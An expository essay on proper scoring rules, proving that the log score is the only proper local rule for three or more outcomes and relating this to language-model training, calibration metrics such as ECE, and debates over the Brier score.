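# The log score, locality, and what next-token training implies about a language model's beliefs

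## Scoring rules, language models and calibration

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. For example, it can score a forecast of a 70% chance of rain after the day turns out wet or dry. Meteorologists devised such rules to compare weather forecasts, and economists later used them to find out what people really think. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, forecast the next piece of text. For most of a model's training, developers score it with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Much of what anyone can infer from a model's probabilities depends on the properties of this rule. These properties affect whether those probabilities deserve to count as beliefs and what happens to them when developers later train the model by other means.

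Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952, and in 1956 John McCarthy clearly stated the condition a rule must meet to prevent such exploitation.

### Four scores and the condition of honesty

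Write q for a forecast, q(x) for the probability it puts on outcome x, and S(q, x) for the score when x occurs. Higher is better, and a loss is a score with its sign reversed. (Conventions differ. Waghmare and Ziegel note that most recent work treats scores as penalties, so a formula may turn up elsewhere with the opposite sign.)

Suppose tomorrow will be dry, rainy or snowy, and a forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it rains, four common scoring rules give the following scores.

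| Scoring rule | S(q, x) | Score when it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Log | ln q(x) | ln 0.3 = −1.204 |
| Brier | −[(1 − q(x))² + the sum of q(y)² over the outcomes y that did not happen] | −(0.49 + 0.36 + 0.01) = −0.860 |
| Spherical | q(x) ÷ √(the sum of q(y)² over all outcomes) | 0.3 ÷ √0.46 = 0.442 |
| Linear | q(x) | 0.300 |

The numbers are on different scales, so they can't be meaningfully compared across rows. A single score is also weak evidence about the forecaster, since anyone who had given rain a probability of 1 would have done better under all four rules, perhaps by luck. The important quantity is the score a forecaster can expect before the outcome is known. If the forecaster's real probabilities are p, the expected score for reporting q is the sum over outcomes of p(x) S(q, x).

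A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report q has a higher expected score than the honest report, q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a strictly proper rule gives forecasters no incentive to report anything other than what they actually believe.

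Now let 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 be the real probabilities, and compare three things the forecaster might report.

| Report (dry, rain, snow) | Expected log | Expected Brier | Expected spherical | Expected linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.898 | −0.540 | 0.678 | 0.460 |
| (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | −1.003 | −0.605 | 0.650 | 0.530 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −∞ | −0.800 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The honest report ranks last under the linear score. The expected score is 0.6 q(dry) + 0.3 q(rain) + 0.1 q(snow), so each hundredth of probability that the forecaster moves from rain to dry adds a constant 0.003. The best report is therefore (1, 0, 0), even though the forecaster is not certain that it will be dry. Gneiting and Raftery remark that the linear score is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal", which is that paying people by the probability they gave to the truth sounds fair.

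The expected Brier score equals a constant, here −0.54, minus the squared distance between q and p, so it is highest only when q = p.

The log score needs one fact about logarithms, that ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Take the expected score of some report q and subtract that of the honest report, assuming for simplicity that every p(x) is above zero:

Σ p(x) ln q(x) − Σ p(x) ln p(x) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1] = 1 − 1 = 0

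So only the true probabilities get the highest expected log score. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the amount by which another report's expected score falls below that maximum. In the table, it is infinite for (1, 0, 0) because that report assigns zero probability to rain and snow, which together have a 40% chance.

A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. One such rule scores a forecast 1 if the outcome it gave the highest probability occurs, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many forecasts, this is plain accuracy. Gneiting and Raftery list it as proper but not strictly proper, and the weather example shows why. The forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (1, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) all have an expected score of 0.6. An honest forecast gets the highest expected score, but so does any other forecast that gives the same outcome the highest probability.

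The log and linear scores are local, meaning they depend only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the forecast divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only rule that is both local and proper. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, credit this result to the statistician José Bernardo.

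### Language models as forecasters

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability for every possible next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in its introductory example, where the model should assign a high probability to "jumps" after "The quick brown fox".

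By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose a model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.5 after "The quick brown fox", then gives "over" 0.8, then "the" 0.9. The three-word continuation has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The rule holds at any length, so a model that predicts only one token at a time also defines a probability for every whole document.

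Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The log score of the continuation is ln 0.36 = ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 = −1.022, or −0.341 per token on average. The negative of that average, 0.341, is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise in training, so minimising the loss is the same as maximising the average log score. The training program runs the model over real text, takes the log of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the average. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states the corresponding result for whole documents, that the loss per token times the length of the document equals the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the document.

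Because the log score is strictly proper, training on it pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that in some context one word comes next 60% of the time in the training text, a second word 30% and a third 10%. The model's average log score in that context is the expected score from the table above, which is highest when the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem that the average of a strictly proper score over contexts and outcomes is highest only when the forecast in almost every context matches the true conditional probabilities. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows, by multiplying the forecasts together, that if every next-token forecast is right, so is the probability of every text.

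Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. In the context just described, the lowest attainable loss is 0.898 per token, which is the entropy of the text there. Only the loss above that amount measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A real network has limited capacity and finite data, and the argument doesn't guarantee that it reaches this optimum.

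### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and the log score does not govern all of them.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, with cross-entropy as the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model, which is the standard name, and calls everything that comes later post-training.

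Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it as the same likelihood loss on new data, so the log score still applies, but the model now predicts text from a curated sample of how an assistant should reply.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, each output receives a reward, and training raises the average reward. Researchers then call the model a policy, meaning a distribution over outputs to be adjusted. Training no longer uses the log score, which favors honest probabilities.

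The reward comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from people's preferences between outputs, usually through a second model trained to predict those preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, and the standard reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why a developer might prefer checkable answers. Every problem in its training set has an unambiguous test, so there is no need for a separate reward model whose noise could swamp the signal.

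### Calibration and how to measure it

Researchers usually can't know the true probabilities behind real questions, but they can check calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct. The same test works whether the probability comes from the model's own computation or from a number it writes in its reply.

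Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single answer given a probability of 0.7 can never look calibrated, because it is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Ten such answers are perfectly calibrated if seven are correct. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that calibration is useful because it lets a user predict how many events in a set will occur, though not which ones.

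Because a model rarely repeats the same confidence, the usual method is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots, for each bin, the share of correct answers against the mean confidence. Calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average absolute gap between mean confidence and share correct, with each bin weighted by its number of answers.

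Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a toy case of nine classifications of animals as cat, dog or toad. In five bins of equal width, of which the lowest two are empty, they come out like this:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

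The ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.200) ÷ 9 = 0.104. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the middle bin and clearly overconfident in the top one.

The ECE depends heavily on the bins. When Pavlovic sorts the same nine answers into ten bins instead of five, the ECE rises to 0.176. If the one answer at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above that boundary rather than the one below, the ECE becomes 0.236. Nine answers are an extreme case, but the problem does not vanish with more data, so *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) treats ECE as a tool for comparison and not as a certificate. ECE values from different binning schemes are not comparable. Damani and colleagues use ten bins for language models.

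This form of ECE also covers only the answer with the highest probability. Lane describes stricter versions, which require the probabilities of every class to match the frequencies, either one class at a time or all together. A model can pass the first test and fail the stricter ones, which matters when an unlikely answer would have serious consequences if it were correct.

### Calibrated and uninformative

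A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains every odd day and stays dry every even day. One forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. Another predicts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated over any even number of days, but the second forecaster's predictions don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. A third forecaster recognizes the pattern but is underconfident, predicting 75% on odd days and 25% on even days.

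| Forecast of rain (odd days, even days) | ECE | Mean squared error | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.288 |

The squared error here is half the Brier loss, since the Brier formula counts the error for both rain and no rain. The timid forecaster has the worst ECE of the three but easily beats the one who says 50% on both proper scores, and would also be more useful to someone planning a picnic.

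Foster and Hart explain the disagreement by splitting the squared error into two parts. The calibration part measures how far each stated probability lies from the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement part measures how mixed those days are. The constant 50% forecast has no calibration error but a refinement error of 0.25, because it puts equal numbers of wet and dry days in a single bin. The timid forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but gives them the wrong probabilities, which produces a calibration error of 0.0625. Relabelling 75% as 100% and 25% as 0% would remove this error, whereas relabelling cannot improve the constant forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised procedure can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather, so forecasters can achieve it without knowing the long-run frequency of rain.

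If the correct options on a four-choice test are spread evenly, a model that answers "A" to every question with 25% confidence also has an ECE of zero, even though it is no more accurate than random guessing. Pavlovic notes that some researchers therefore report the Brier score or the log loss alongside ECE.

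## Why the log score is the only local proper scoring rule

Suppose two forecasters both give rain a probability of 0.3. The first gives dry weather 0.6 and snow 0.1, while the second gives each of them 0.35. If it rains, both forecasters get a log score of −1.204, because the log score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the other outcomes. The first forecaster gets −0.860 and the second gets −0.735, because 0.6² + 0.1² is larger than 0.35² + 0.35².

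Any function of the probability given to the actual outcome is a local score, and many scores are proper. But when there are three or more outcomes, only the log score is both. The proof takes a few lines and also shows why every other local score fails to be proper.

### The proof

Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes and a scoring rule has the form S(q, x) = f(q(x)), so that the score depends only on the probability q(x) given to the outcome x that occurred. If the rule is strictly proper, then f(t) = a ln t + b, where a is a positive constant and b is any constant.

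Assume for the moment that f has a derivative f′, the rate at which the score rises with extra probability. A forecaster whose true probabilities are p starts from the honest report and considers moving a tiny amount of probability, ε, from outcome j to outcome i. If i occurs, the score will be higher by about ε f′(p(i)). That happens with probability p(i), so the expected gain is ε p(i) f′(p(i)). By the same reasoning, the expected loss from having less on j is ε p(j) f′(p(j)). If the gain were larger than the loss, the forecaster should make the move, and if it were smaller, the opposite move would pay. Honesty can be the best policy only if the two are equal:

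p(i) f′(p(i)) = p(j) f′(p(j))

The same f has to work for every belief. With a third outcome to take up the remainder, p(i) and p(j) can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so the equation holds for all such pairs. It also holds for pairs that add up to 1 or more, such as 0.7 and 0.6. Each of these can appear in a forecast with 0.1, so 0.7 f′(0.7) = 0.1 f′(0.1) = 0.6 f′(0.6). Hence t f′(t) is the same for every t between 0 and 1.

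If we call that value a, then f′(t) = a/t, and integrating gives f(t) = a ln t + b. The constant a must be positive, because if it were zero, every forecast would get the same score, and if it were negative, the honest report would have the lowest expected score instead of the highest. Conversely, we already showed from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1 that the log score is strictly proper.

The equation means that the score's slope must be inversely proportional to the probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks dry weather has a 60% chance and snow 10%. A small increase in the probability reported for dry weather is six times as likely to count toward the score as the same increase for snow. For the forecaster to have no reason to shift probability between them, the increase for dry weather must add a sixth as much to the score when it counts. Only a logarithmic curve has a slope that falls in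 this way as the probability rises.

The constant a only sets the unit. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2, for instance, multiplies every score by 1.443 and expresses it in bits. The offset b can differ between outcomes, because the argument still works if each outcome x has its own function, though a must still be the same for all of them. Dawid and colleagues state the theorem in this general form: S(q, x) = b(x) + a ln q(x), where higher scores are better. A client could give a forecaster five extra points whenever it snows without affecting the forecast, since no report changes the chance of snow.

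In the early 1970s, Aczel and Ostrowski proved the theorem in *On the Characterization of Shannon's Entropy by Shannon's Inequality* without assuming that f is differentiable, continuous or even increasing. They compare two forecasters who disagree about two outcomes but agree on the pair's total probability and on everything else. Under a proper rule, neither can expect to gain by giving the other's report. This gives two inequalities, which together show that f never decreases as the probability rises. Such a function has a derivative at almost every point, and one such point is enough, because propriety then fixes the slope everywhere else. The argument needs the rule to be proper for only one number of outcomes, as long as that number is greater than two.

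### With two outcomes, every rule is local

The proof fails when there are only two outcomes. If rain has probability t, no rain must have probability 1 − t, because there is no third outcome to take some of the remainder. Propriety then relates the slope of f at t only to its slope at 1 − t. For example, the slope at 0.7 constrains the slope at 0.3 but not the slope at 0.6.

With only two possible outcomes, locality excludes nothing. Two forecasters who agree on the probability of rain must also agree on the probability of no rain, so a score that depends on the whole forecast is a function of that one probability. On a yes/no question, the Brier score is f(t) = −2(1 − t)², where t is the probability given to what happened. Then t f′(t) = 4t(1 − t), which is unchanged when t and 1 − t are swapped, as propriety requires. Aczel and Ostrowski's counterexample, 2t − t², is the same score with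 a different scale and offset.

There are infinitely many others. Take any positive, continuous function g with g(t) = g(1 − t) and choose f so that f′(t) = g(t)/t. If the true probability of rain is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected score changes with r at the rate

g(r)(p − r) ÷ [r(1 − r)]

This is positive when r < p and negative when r > p, so the best report is p. A constant g gives the log score, and g(t) = t(1 − t) gives the Brier score. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) is about how to mark tests on which students give a probability to each answer. For questions with two possible answers, it describes a method that produces "a virtually inexhaustible number" of suitable scoring systems.

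A two-outcome rule can even have jumps. McCutcheon's *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (2019) adds a stepped penalty to the usual squared error. The extra penalty is 3 if the actual outcome had a stated probability below one third, 1 if it had between one third and two thirds, and 0 above that. Suppose a forecaster who believes rain has probability p raises the stated probability from just under one third to just over it. The step penalty falls from 3 to 1 if it rains and rises from 0 to 1 if it stays dry. The change therefore lowers the expected step penalty when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is greater than one third. Only forecasters whose true belief is above one third gain by crossing it, so the rule is still strictly proper.

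The two-outcome exception has long been overlooked. According to Aczel and Ostrowski, John McCarthy announced the uniqueness theorem in a 1956 paper, crediting the mathematician Andrew Gleason, but gave no proof and did not exclude the case of two outcomes. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that Gleason had found an error affecting the case of two possible weathers, but that by then he "had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue". *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) repeats the mistake. It starts from the two-outcome condition, t f′(t) = (1 − t) f′(1 − t), and concludes that f must be a logarithm, but the Brier score satisfies the same condition. The conclusion still holds because the paper also assumes that the score for a product of two probabilities is the sum of their scores plus a constant. For a continuous f, that assumption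 alone produces a logarithm, whether or not the score is proper.

Because of this exception, the theorem applies to a language model's next-token forecasts but not to its confidence that an answer is right. A next-token forecast covers a whole vocabulary, so a developer who wants honest probabilities and a loss that depends only on the probability of the token that came next has to use the log score. When a model gives 80% confidence in an answer, the only outcomes are right and wrong. The log score, the Brier score and countless others are all local and strictly proper in that case, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. On a four-option test, the theorem applies if the model gives a probability for every option, but not if it gives only its confidence in the option it picked.

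### Who proved what

The proof that no other local score is proper came 14 years after Good proposed the log score. McCutcheon credits it to Shuford and colleagues, whose 1966 paper assumes a differentiable f. The abstract mentions it only as "a negative result" about questions with more than two possible answers, which may be one reason it did not become better known. The result was bad news for exam marking because Shuford and colleagues considered the log score impossible to use in practice. McCutcheon quotes them as saying that nobody can give a student a score of minus infinity.

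Leonard Savage's 1971 result was more general. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him and McCarthy with characterising all proper rules on a finite set of outcomes, local or not. Under any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the forecaster's beliefs, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. Every such function also produces a proper rule, since its tangent at the reported forecast gives the score for each outcome.

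Statisticians usually cite Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) for the uniqueness theorem. Bernardo was studying how to design experiments. Scientists often can't say how useful their results will be, so it is hard to choose the experiment with the highest expected utility. Bernardo showed that choosing the experiment with the highest expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, given locality, a reasonable constraint on how the scientist values the reported conclusions. Locality introduces the same logarithm that appears in Claude Shannon's measure of information.

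Others had removed the differentiability condition before McCutcheon, who presents this step as new. Shuford and colleagues assumed the condition, but Aczel and Ostrowski describe a proof without it that P. Fischer had already published, a version that Alfréd Rényi left unpublished at his death, and an independent proof by Gleason. Aczel and Ostrowski's own theorem is also slightly stronger than McCutcheon's, which assumes that a higher probability for the actual outcome always earns a strictly better score.

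### What other local scores reward

The theorem implies that with three or more outcomes, any local score that is not a logarithm will sometimes make a dishonest report the best one. How far that report is from the honest one depends on the score. The family f(t) = tᵃ/a, with a below 1, is convenient for studying this. At a = ½ the score is twice the square root of the probability, and as a approaches 1 it approaches the linear score. The log score is the limiting case as a approaches 0, because subtracting the constant 1/a does not change incentives and (tᵃ − 1)/a approaches ln t.

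As before, the forecaster moves probability between outcomes until p(i) q(i)ᵃ⁻¹ is equal for all of them. The best report q(i) is therefore proportional to p(i) raised to the power 1/(1 − a). For true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are as follows.

| a | Power applied to p | Best report (dry, rain, snow) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | (0.473, 0.334, 0.193) |
| 0 (log score) | 1 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |
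| 0.25 | 1.33 | (0.672, 0.267, 0.062) |
| 0.5 | 2 | (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) |
| 0.75 | 4 | (0.940, 0.059, 0.001) |
| 0.9 | 10 | (0.999, 0.001, 0.000) |
| 1 (linear score) | no finite power | (1, 0, 0) |

At a = ½, the honest report has an expected score of 1.321, and the exaggerated report in the table has 1.356. The square root penalizes low probabilities too little. Its slope gets steeper as the probability shrinks, but not by enough to make up for how rarely an unlikely outcome occurs, so the forecaster scores better by understating the chance of snow. Negative values of a have the opposite effect. At a = −1 the score is −1/t, which penalizes low probabilities so heavily that the forecaster hedges by giving snow nearly twice its true chance.

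Setting a language model's temperature raises its probabilities to a power and rescales them. The software divides the network's outputs by the temperature, which users can set, before the softmax, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens still more likely. The best report under this family is the honest forecast at temperature 1 − a. A network that perfectly optimised the square-root score on next tokens would therefore behave, in every context, like a network trained with the log score and then run at temperature 0.5. But the exaggeration would be in the trained weights, and a user reading off the probabilities might take them for frequencies.

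For any a below 1, anyone who knows which score was used can recover the forecaster's belief from the report. Under the square-root score, taking the square roots of 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022 and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives back 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Recovery is impossible under the linear score, because a report of (1, 0, 0) could come from someone who is certain that it will be dry or from someone who thinks dry weather is only slightly more likely than rain. Recovery gets harder as a approaches 1. At a = 0.9, a small error in a reported probability of 0.001 makes a large difference to the belief it implies. Other local scores, such as the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, distort the forecast differently.

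There is also a way to make these scores proper, but it gives up locality. For positive a, subtract from tᵃ/a a penalty that depends on the whole forecast:

S(q, x) = q(x)ᵃ/a − [the sum of q(y)¹⁺ᵃ over all outcomes y] ÷ (1 + a)

The expected score now changes with each q(y) at the rate q(y)ᵃ⁻¹[p(y) − q(y)]. This rate is positive when q(y) is below p(y) and negative when it is above, so the honest report maximizes the expected score. In the example with a = ½, the honest report now has an expected score of 0.881, compared with 0.835 for the exaggerated one. With a = 1, the formula turns the linear score into the Brier score, up to a scale factor and an added constant. The formula gives the α-power family, with α = 1 + a, which Shao and colleagues list among the strictly proper rules for language generation.

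As *a* shrinks towards 0, the penalty becomes the sum of the forecast's probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the log score also has a penalty, but it is the same for every forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel turn this into a second proof of uniqueness. They start from the general characterisation of proper rules and show that a differentiable local score always has a penalty term computed from the whole forecast, and that this term is constant only if the score is a logarithm.

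### Wider kinds of locality

The word "essentially" in statements of the theorem also covers rules that depend on slightly more than the probability of the actual outcome. The best-studied ones apply to continuous quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature. A forecast of such a quantity is a density, a curve where the area under any range is the probability of that range. These rules can score the forecast using the curve's height, slope and curvature at the actual temperature.

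Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, call a rule local of order m if it uses only the density and its first m derivatives at the outcome. The log score is the only proper rule of order zero. They found further proper rules of every positive even order and none of odd order.

The best-known rule of order two comes from a method that Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005. With higher scores counting as better, it is

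S(q, x) = −(ln q)″(x) − ½[(ln q)′(x)]²

Hyvärinen started from the squared difference between the slopes of ln q and ln p, averaged over outcomes drawn from the true density p. Half of that average measures how wrong the forecast q is, but it contains the slope of ln p, which is unknown. Expanding the square gives three terms. The first involves only p, so the forecast can't affect it. The second is the average of ½[(ln q)′]². The third is minus the average of (ln p)′(ln q)′, which integration by parts turns into the average of (ln q)″, provided that the densities fade quickly enough at the extremes. Dropping the first term leaves the average of ½[(ln q)′]² + (ln q)″, an expression that depends only on the forecast near each outcome. Its negative is the score above.

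For a bell-shaped forecast with mean μ and variance v, the score is 1/v − (x − μ)²/(2v²). Suppose the temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the forecaster reports the correct mean. Reporting a standard deviation of 2 degrees gives an expected score of 0.125. Reporting 1 degree lowers it to −1, and reporting 4 degrees lowers it to 0.055.

This score is useful in practice because it does not require a properly scaled density. Many statistical models specify only the shape of a curve, and the normalising constant, the number that would make the curve's total area equal to 1, can take too much computation to find. Multiplying a density by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, and taking the derivative removes that added constant. Parry and colleagues show that all their rules of order two and above share this property. Waghmare and Ziegel note that score matching, which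 minimises Hyvärinen's score as a loss, has played an important part in generative models, including diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data.

A score that ignores scale can fail to distinguish very different forecasts. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, work out which rules of that order are proper for a broad class of densities that are positive everywhere, and they adapt an example of Peter Huber's to show why positivity matters. In the example, a density has two mirror-image humps, one on each side of zero, and vanishes at zero. One forecaster puts 90% of the probability on the upper hump and another puts 10% there. Their densities differ only by a constant factor on each side, so the slope and curvature of their logarithms are identical wherever an outcome can fall. Hyvärinen's score therefore gives both forecasters the same number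 for any outcome, while the log score gives them different numbers.

Rules of this kind also exist for discrete outcomes, where the score cannot use derivatives. Dawid and colleagues instead specify which outcomes are neighbours and let the score depend on the probabilities of the actual outcome and its neighbours. Their rules use only the ratios between these probabilities, so they also need no normalising constant.

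One of their examples is estimating how many fish live in a lake. A researcher catches a fish at random, tags it if it is new, puts it back and repeats this c times. The number of times each fish is caught roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ = c/N, where N is the unknown number of fish. But the data leave out fish that were never caught, and correcting for this introduces a normalising constant that rules out an explicit maximum-likelihood estimate. The chance of catching a fish k + 1 times divided by the chance of catching it k times is θ/(k + 1), whether or not the data include the uncaught fish. A score built on these ratios estimates θ as the number of catches of fish caught more than once, divided by the number of different fish caught. Suppose 100 catches bring up 80 different fish, 64 of them only once. The other 16 fish account for 36 catches, so the estimate of θ is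 36/80 = 0.45, and the estimated number of fish in the lake is 100/0.45, or about 222.

The log score depends only on the probability of the actual outcome, but that probability depends on a normalising constant. For a language model, the log probability of a token is the network's number for that token minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary. The score therefore depends on every number the network produced, and raising the number for a wrong token lowers it. Dawid and colleagues point out that no proper rule, apart from trivial ones, can depend only on the unscaled number for the actual outcome. Normalising adds little computation in next-token prediction, since the softmax computes the sum anyway. A sum over all possible texts would be far too large to compute, but the chain rule makes it unnecessary.

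## Choosing between the log score and its rivals

The uniqueness theorem doesn't show that a score ought to be local. If a score may depend on the whole forecast, there are infinitely many proper rules to choose from, and they often disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better.

### Reasons to look only at what happened

One argument for locality comes from how evidence bears on theories. If one theory gave rain a probability of 0.6 and another gave it 0.3, a wet day doubles the odds of the first theory relative to the second, however each divided its remaining probability. McCutcheon argues that the forecast the evidence favours should also get the better accuracy score. Only a local score can guarantee this. The log score also matches the size of the change in odds. The first theory scores higher by ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 = ln 2, the logarithm of the factor by which the odds changed,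 and these differences add up from day to day just as the factors multiply.

A forecast can get a better Brier score than another while giving the actual outcome less probability. Suppose the next word of a text is "rain". One forecast gives it 0.3 and puts the other 0.7 on a single wrong word. A second gives it 0.2 and spreads 0.8 evenly over ten wrong words. Their Brier scores are −0.98 and −0.704, so the second scores higher. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proves that such reversals can be arbitrarily large under the quadratic score (the general form of the Brier score) and the spherical score. For example, one forecast can give the outcome a thousand times as much probability as another and still score worse.

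McCutcheon's second argument uses a coin and a die, either of which may be biased. Someone tosses the coin and rolls the die only if the coin lands tails. The possible outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy's forecast is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and Beatrice's is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). They agree about the coin, but Amy gives the die a one-in-three chance of showing six and Beatrice gives it a one-in-two chance. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Both get the same log score, but Amy's squared errors add up to 0.14 and Beatrice's to 0.135, so Amy does worse on squared error because of her opinion about the die.

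A defender of the Brier score can reply that gains in other rounds offset this penalty. Suppose Amy is right about both the coin and the die. She falls 0.005 behind Beatrice whenever the coin lands heads, but gains enough on tails to average 0.005 ahead per round, so the Brier score ranks the two correctly in the long run. McCutcheon's complaint is stronger when there are only a few rounds to judge by.

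### Very small probabilities

The economist Reinhard Selten acknowledged the log score's link with likelihood but advised against using it. In a 1998 paper he called it hypersensitive, because two forecasts can be almost identical in ordinary distance yet differ by any amount in expected log score. He argued that there is rarely a good theoretical reason to give an event a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, yet that choice could decide a comparison between two theories.

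McCutcheon replies that the choice usually matters very little. Suppose a coin has a 10⁻⁵ chance of landing on its edge. A forecaster who puts that chance at 10⁻¹⁰ loses about 0.0001 per toss on average, and one who puts it at 10⁻⁵⁰ loses about 0.001. But these are long-run averages, and Selten's worry applies to finite samples. If the coin lands on its edge once in 1,000 tosses and otherwise splits evenly between heads and tails, a forecaster who said 10⁻¹⁰ and correctly gave heads and tails equal chances scores worse than one who said 10⁻⁵ but wrongly gave heads a 57% chance.

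Small probabilities are less arbitrary when a forecast consists of many steps. McCutcheon's example is a knockout tournament with 64 competitors, which can unfold in 2⁶³ ways. Even the most likely sequence of results may have a probability of only 2⁻³⁰, but a forecaster can reach that figure in a reasonable way by multiplying the probabilities for individual matches. A page of text is also extremely improbable as a whole, but a model predicts it one token at a time.

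Selten also objected to the infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. McCutcheon considers the penalty fair, since a person who really gave an event no chance would bet against it at any odds. The penalty for a tiny nonzero probability is surprisingly small, about 40 bits for an outcome given a one-in-a-trillion chance. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, rounding aside, so a language model's loss on a token can be large but not infinite. The score's lack of a lower bound causes more trouble when developers use it as part of a reward.

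Bounded scores have the opposite weakness. In an example from Shao and colleagues, one of 100 possible outcomes has a probability of 0.901 and each of the others has 0.001. A forecaster who rounds the 0.901 up to 1 and the rest down to 0 loses only 0.01 in expected Brier score and less than 0.0001 in expected spherical score, while the expected loss under the log score is infinite. The small losses under the bounded scores do little to train a model on the unlikely outcomes, even though those outcomes together occur about a tenth of the time.

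Even so, a good log score does not guarantee good forecasts of extremes. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, under weak conditions, no proper score can assess the far tail of a distribution. For any true distribution of a numerical quantity, there is another distribution with an almost identical expected score but a quite different tail.

### Should the wrong answers count?

The philosopher James Joyce proposed in 1998 that if two different forecasts do equally well on an outcome, their midpoint should do strictly better. When the first outcome occurs, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) ties with (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and their midpoint is Beatrice's forecast, (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The Brier score gives the midpoint a better score, as Joyce's condition requires, but the log score gives all three forecasts −0.357.

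Joyce later defended the condition with the example of an urn holding nine white balls and one black one. A person gives black a probability of 0.1, and the ball drawn is black. Joyce thought we shouldn't advise this person to take a pill that would raise or lower that probability by 0.01 at random. McCutcheon agrees, and the pill would also make the expected log score worse, since the average of ln 0.09 and ln 0.11 is below ln 0.1. But this pill changes the person's confidence in the outcome that happened. With three outcomes, a pill could move probability at random between the two that didn't happen, and McCutcheon sees no harm in that. By 2009 Joyce was treating the condition as optional.

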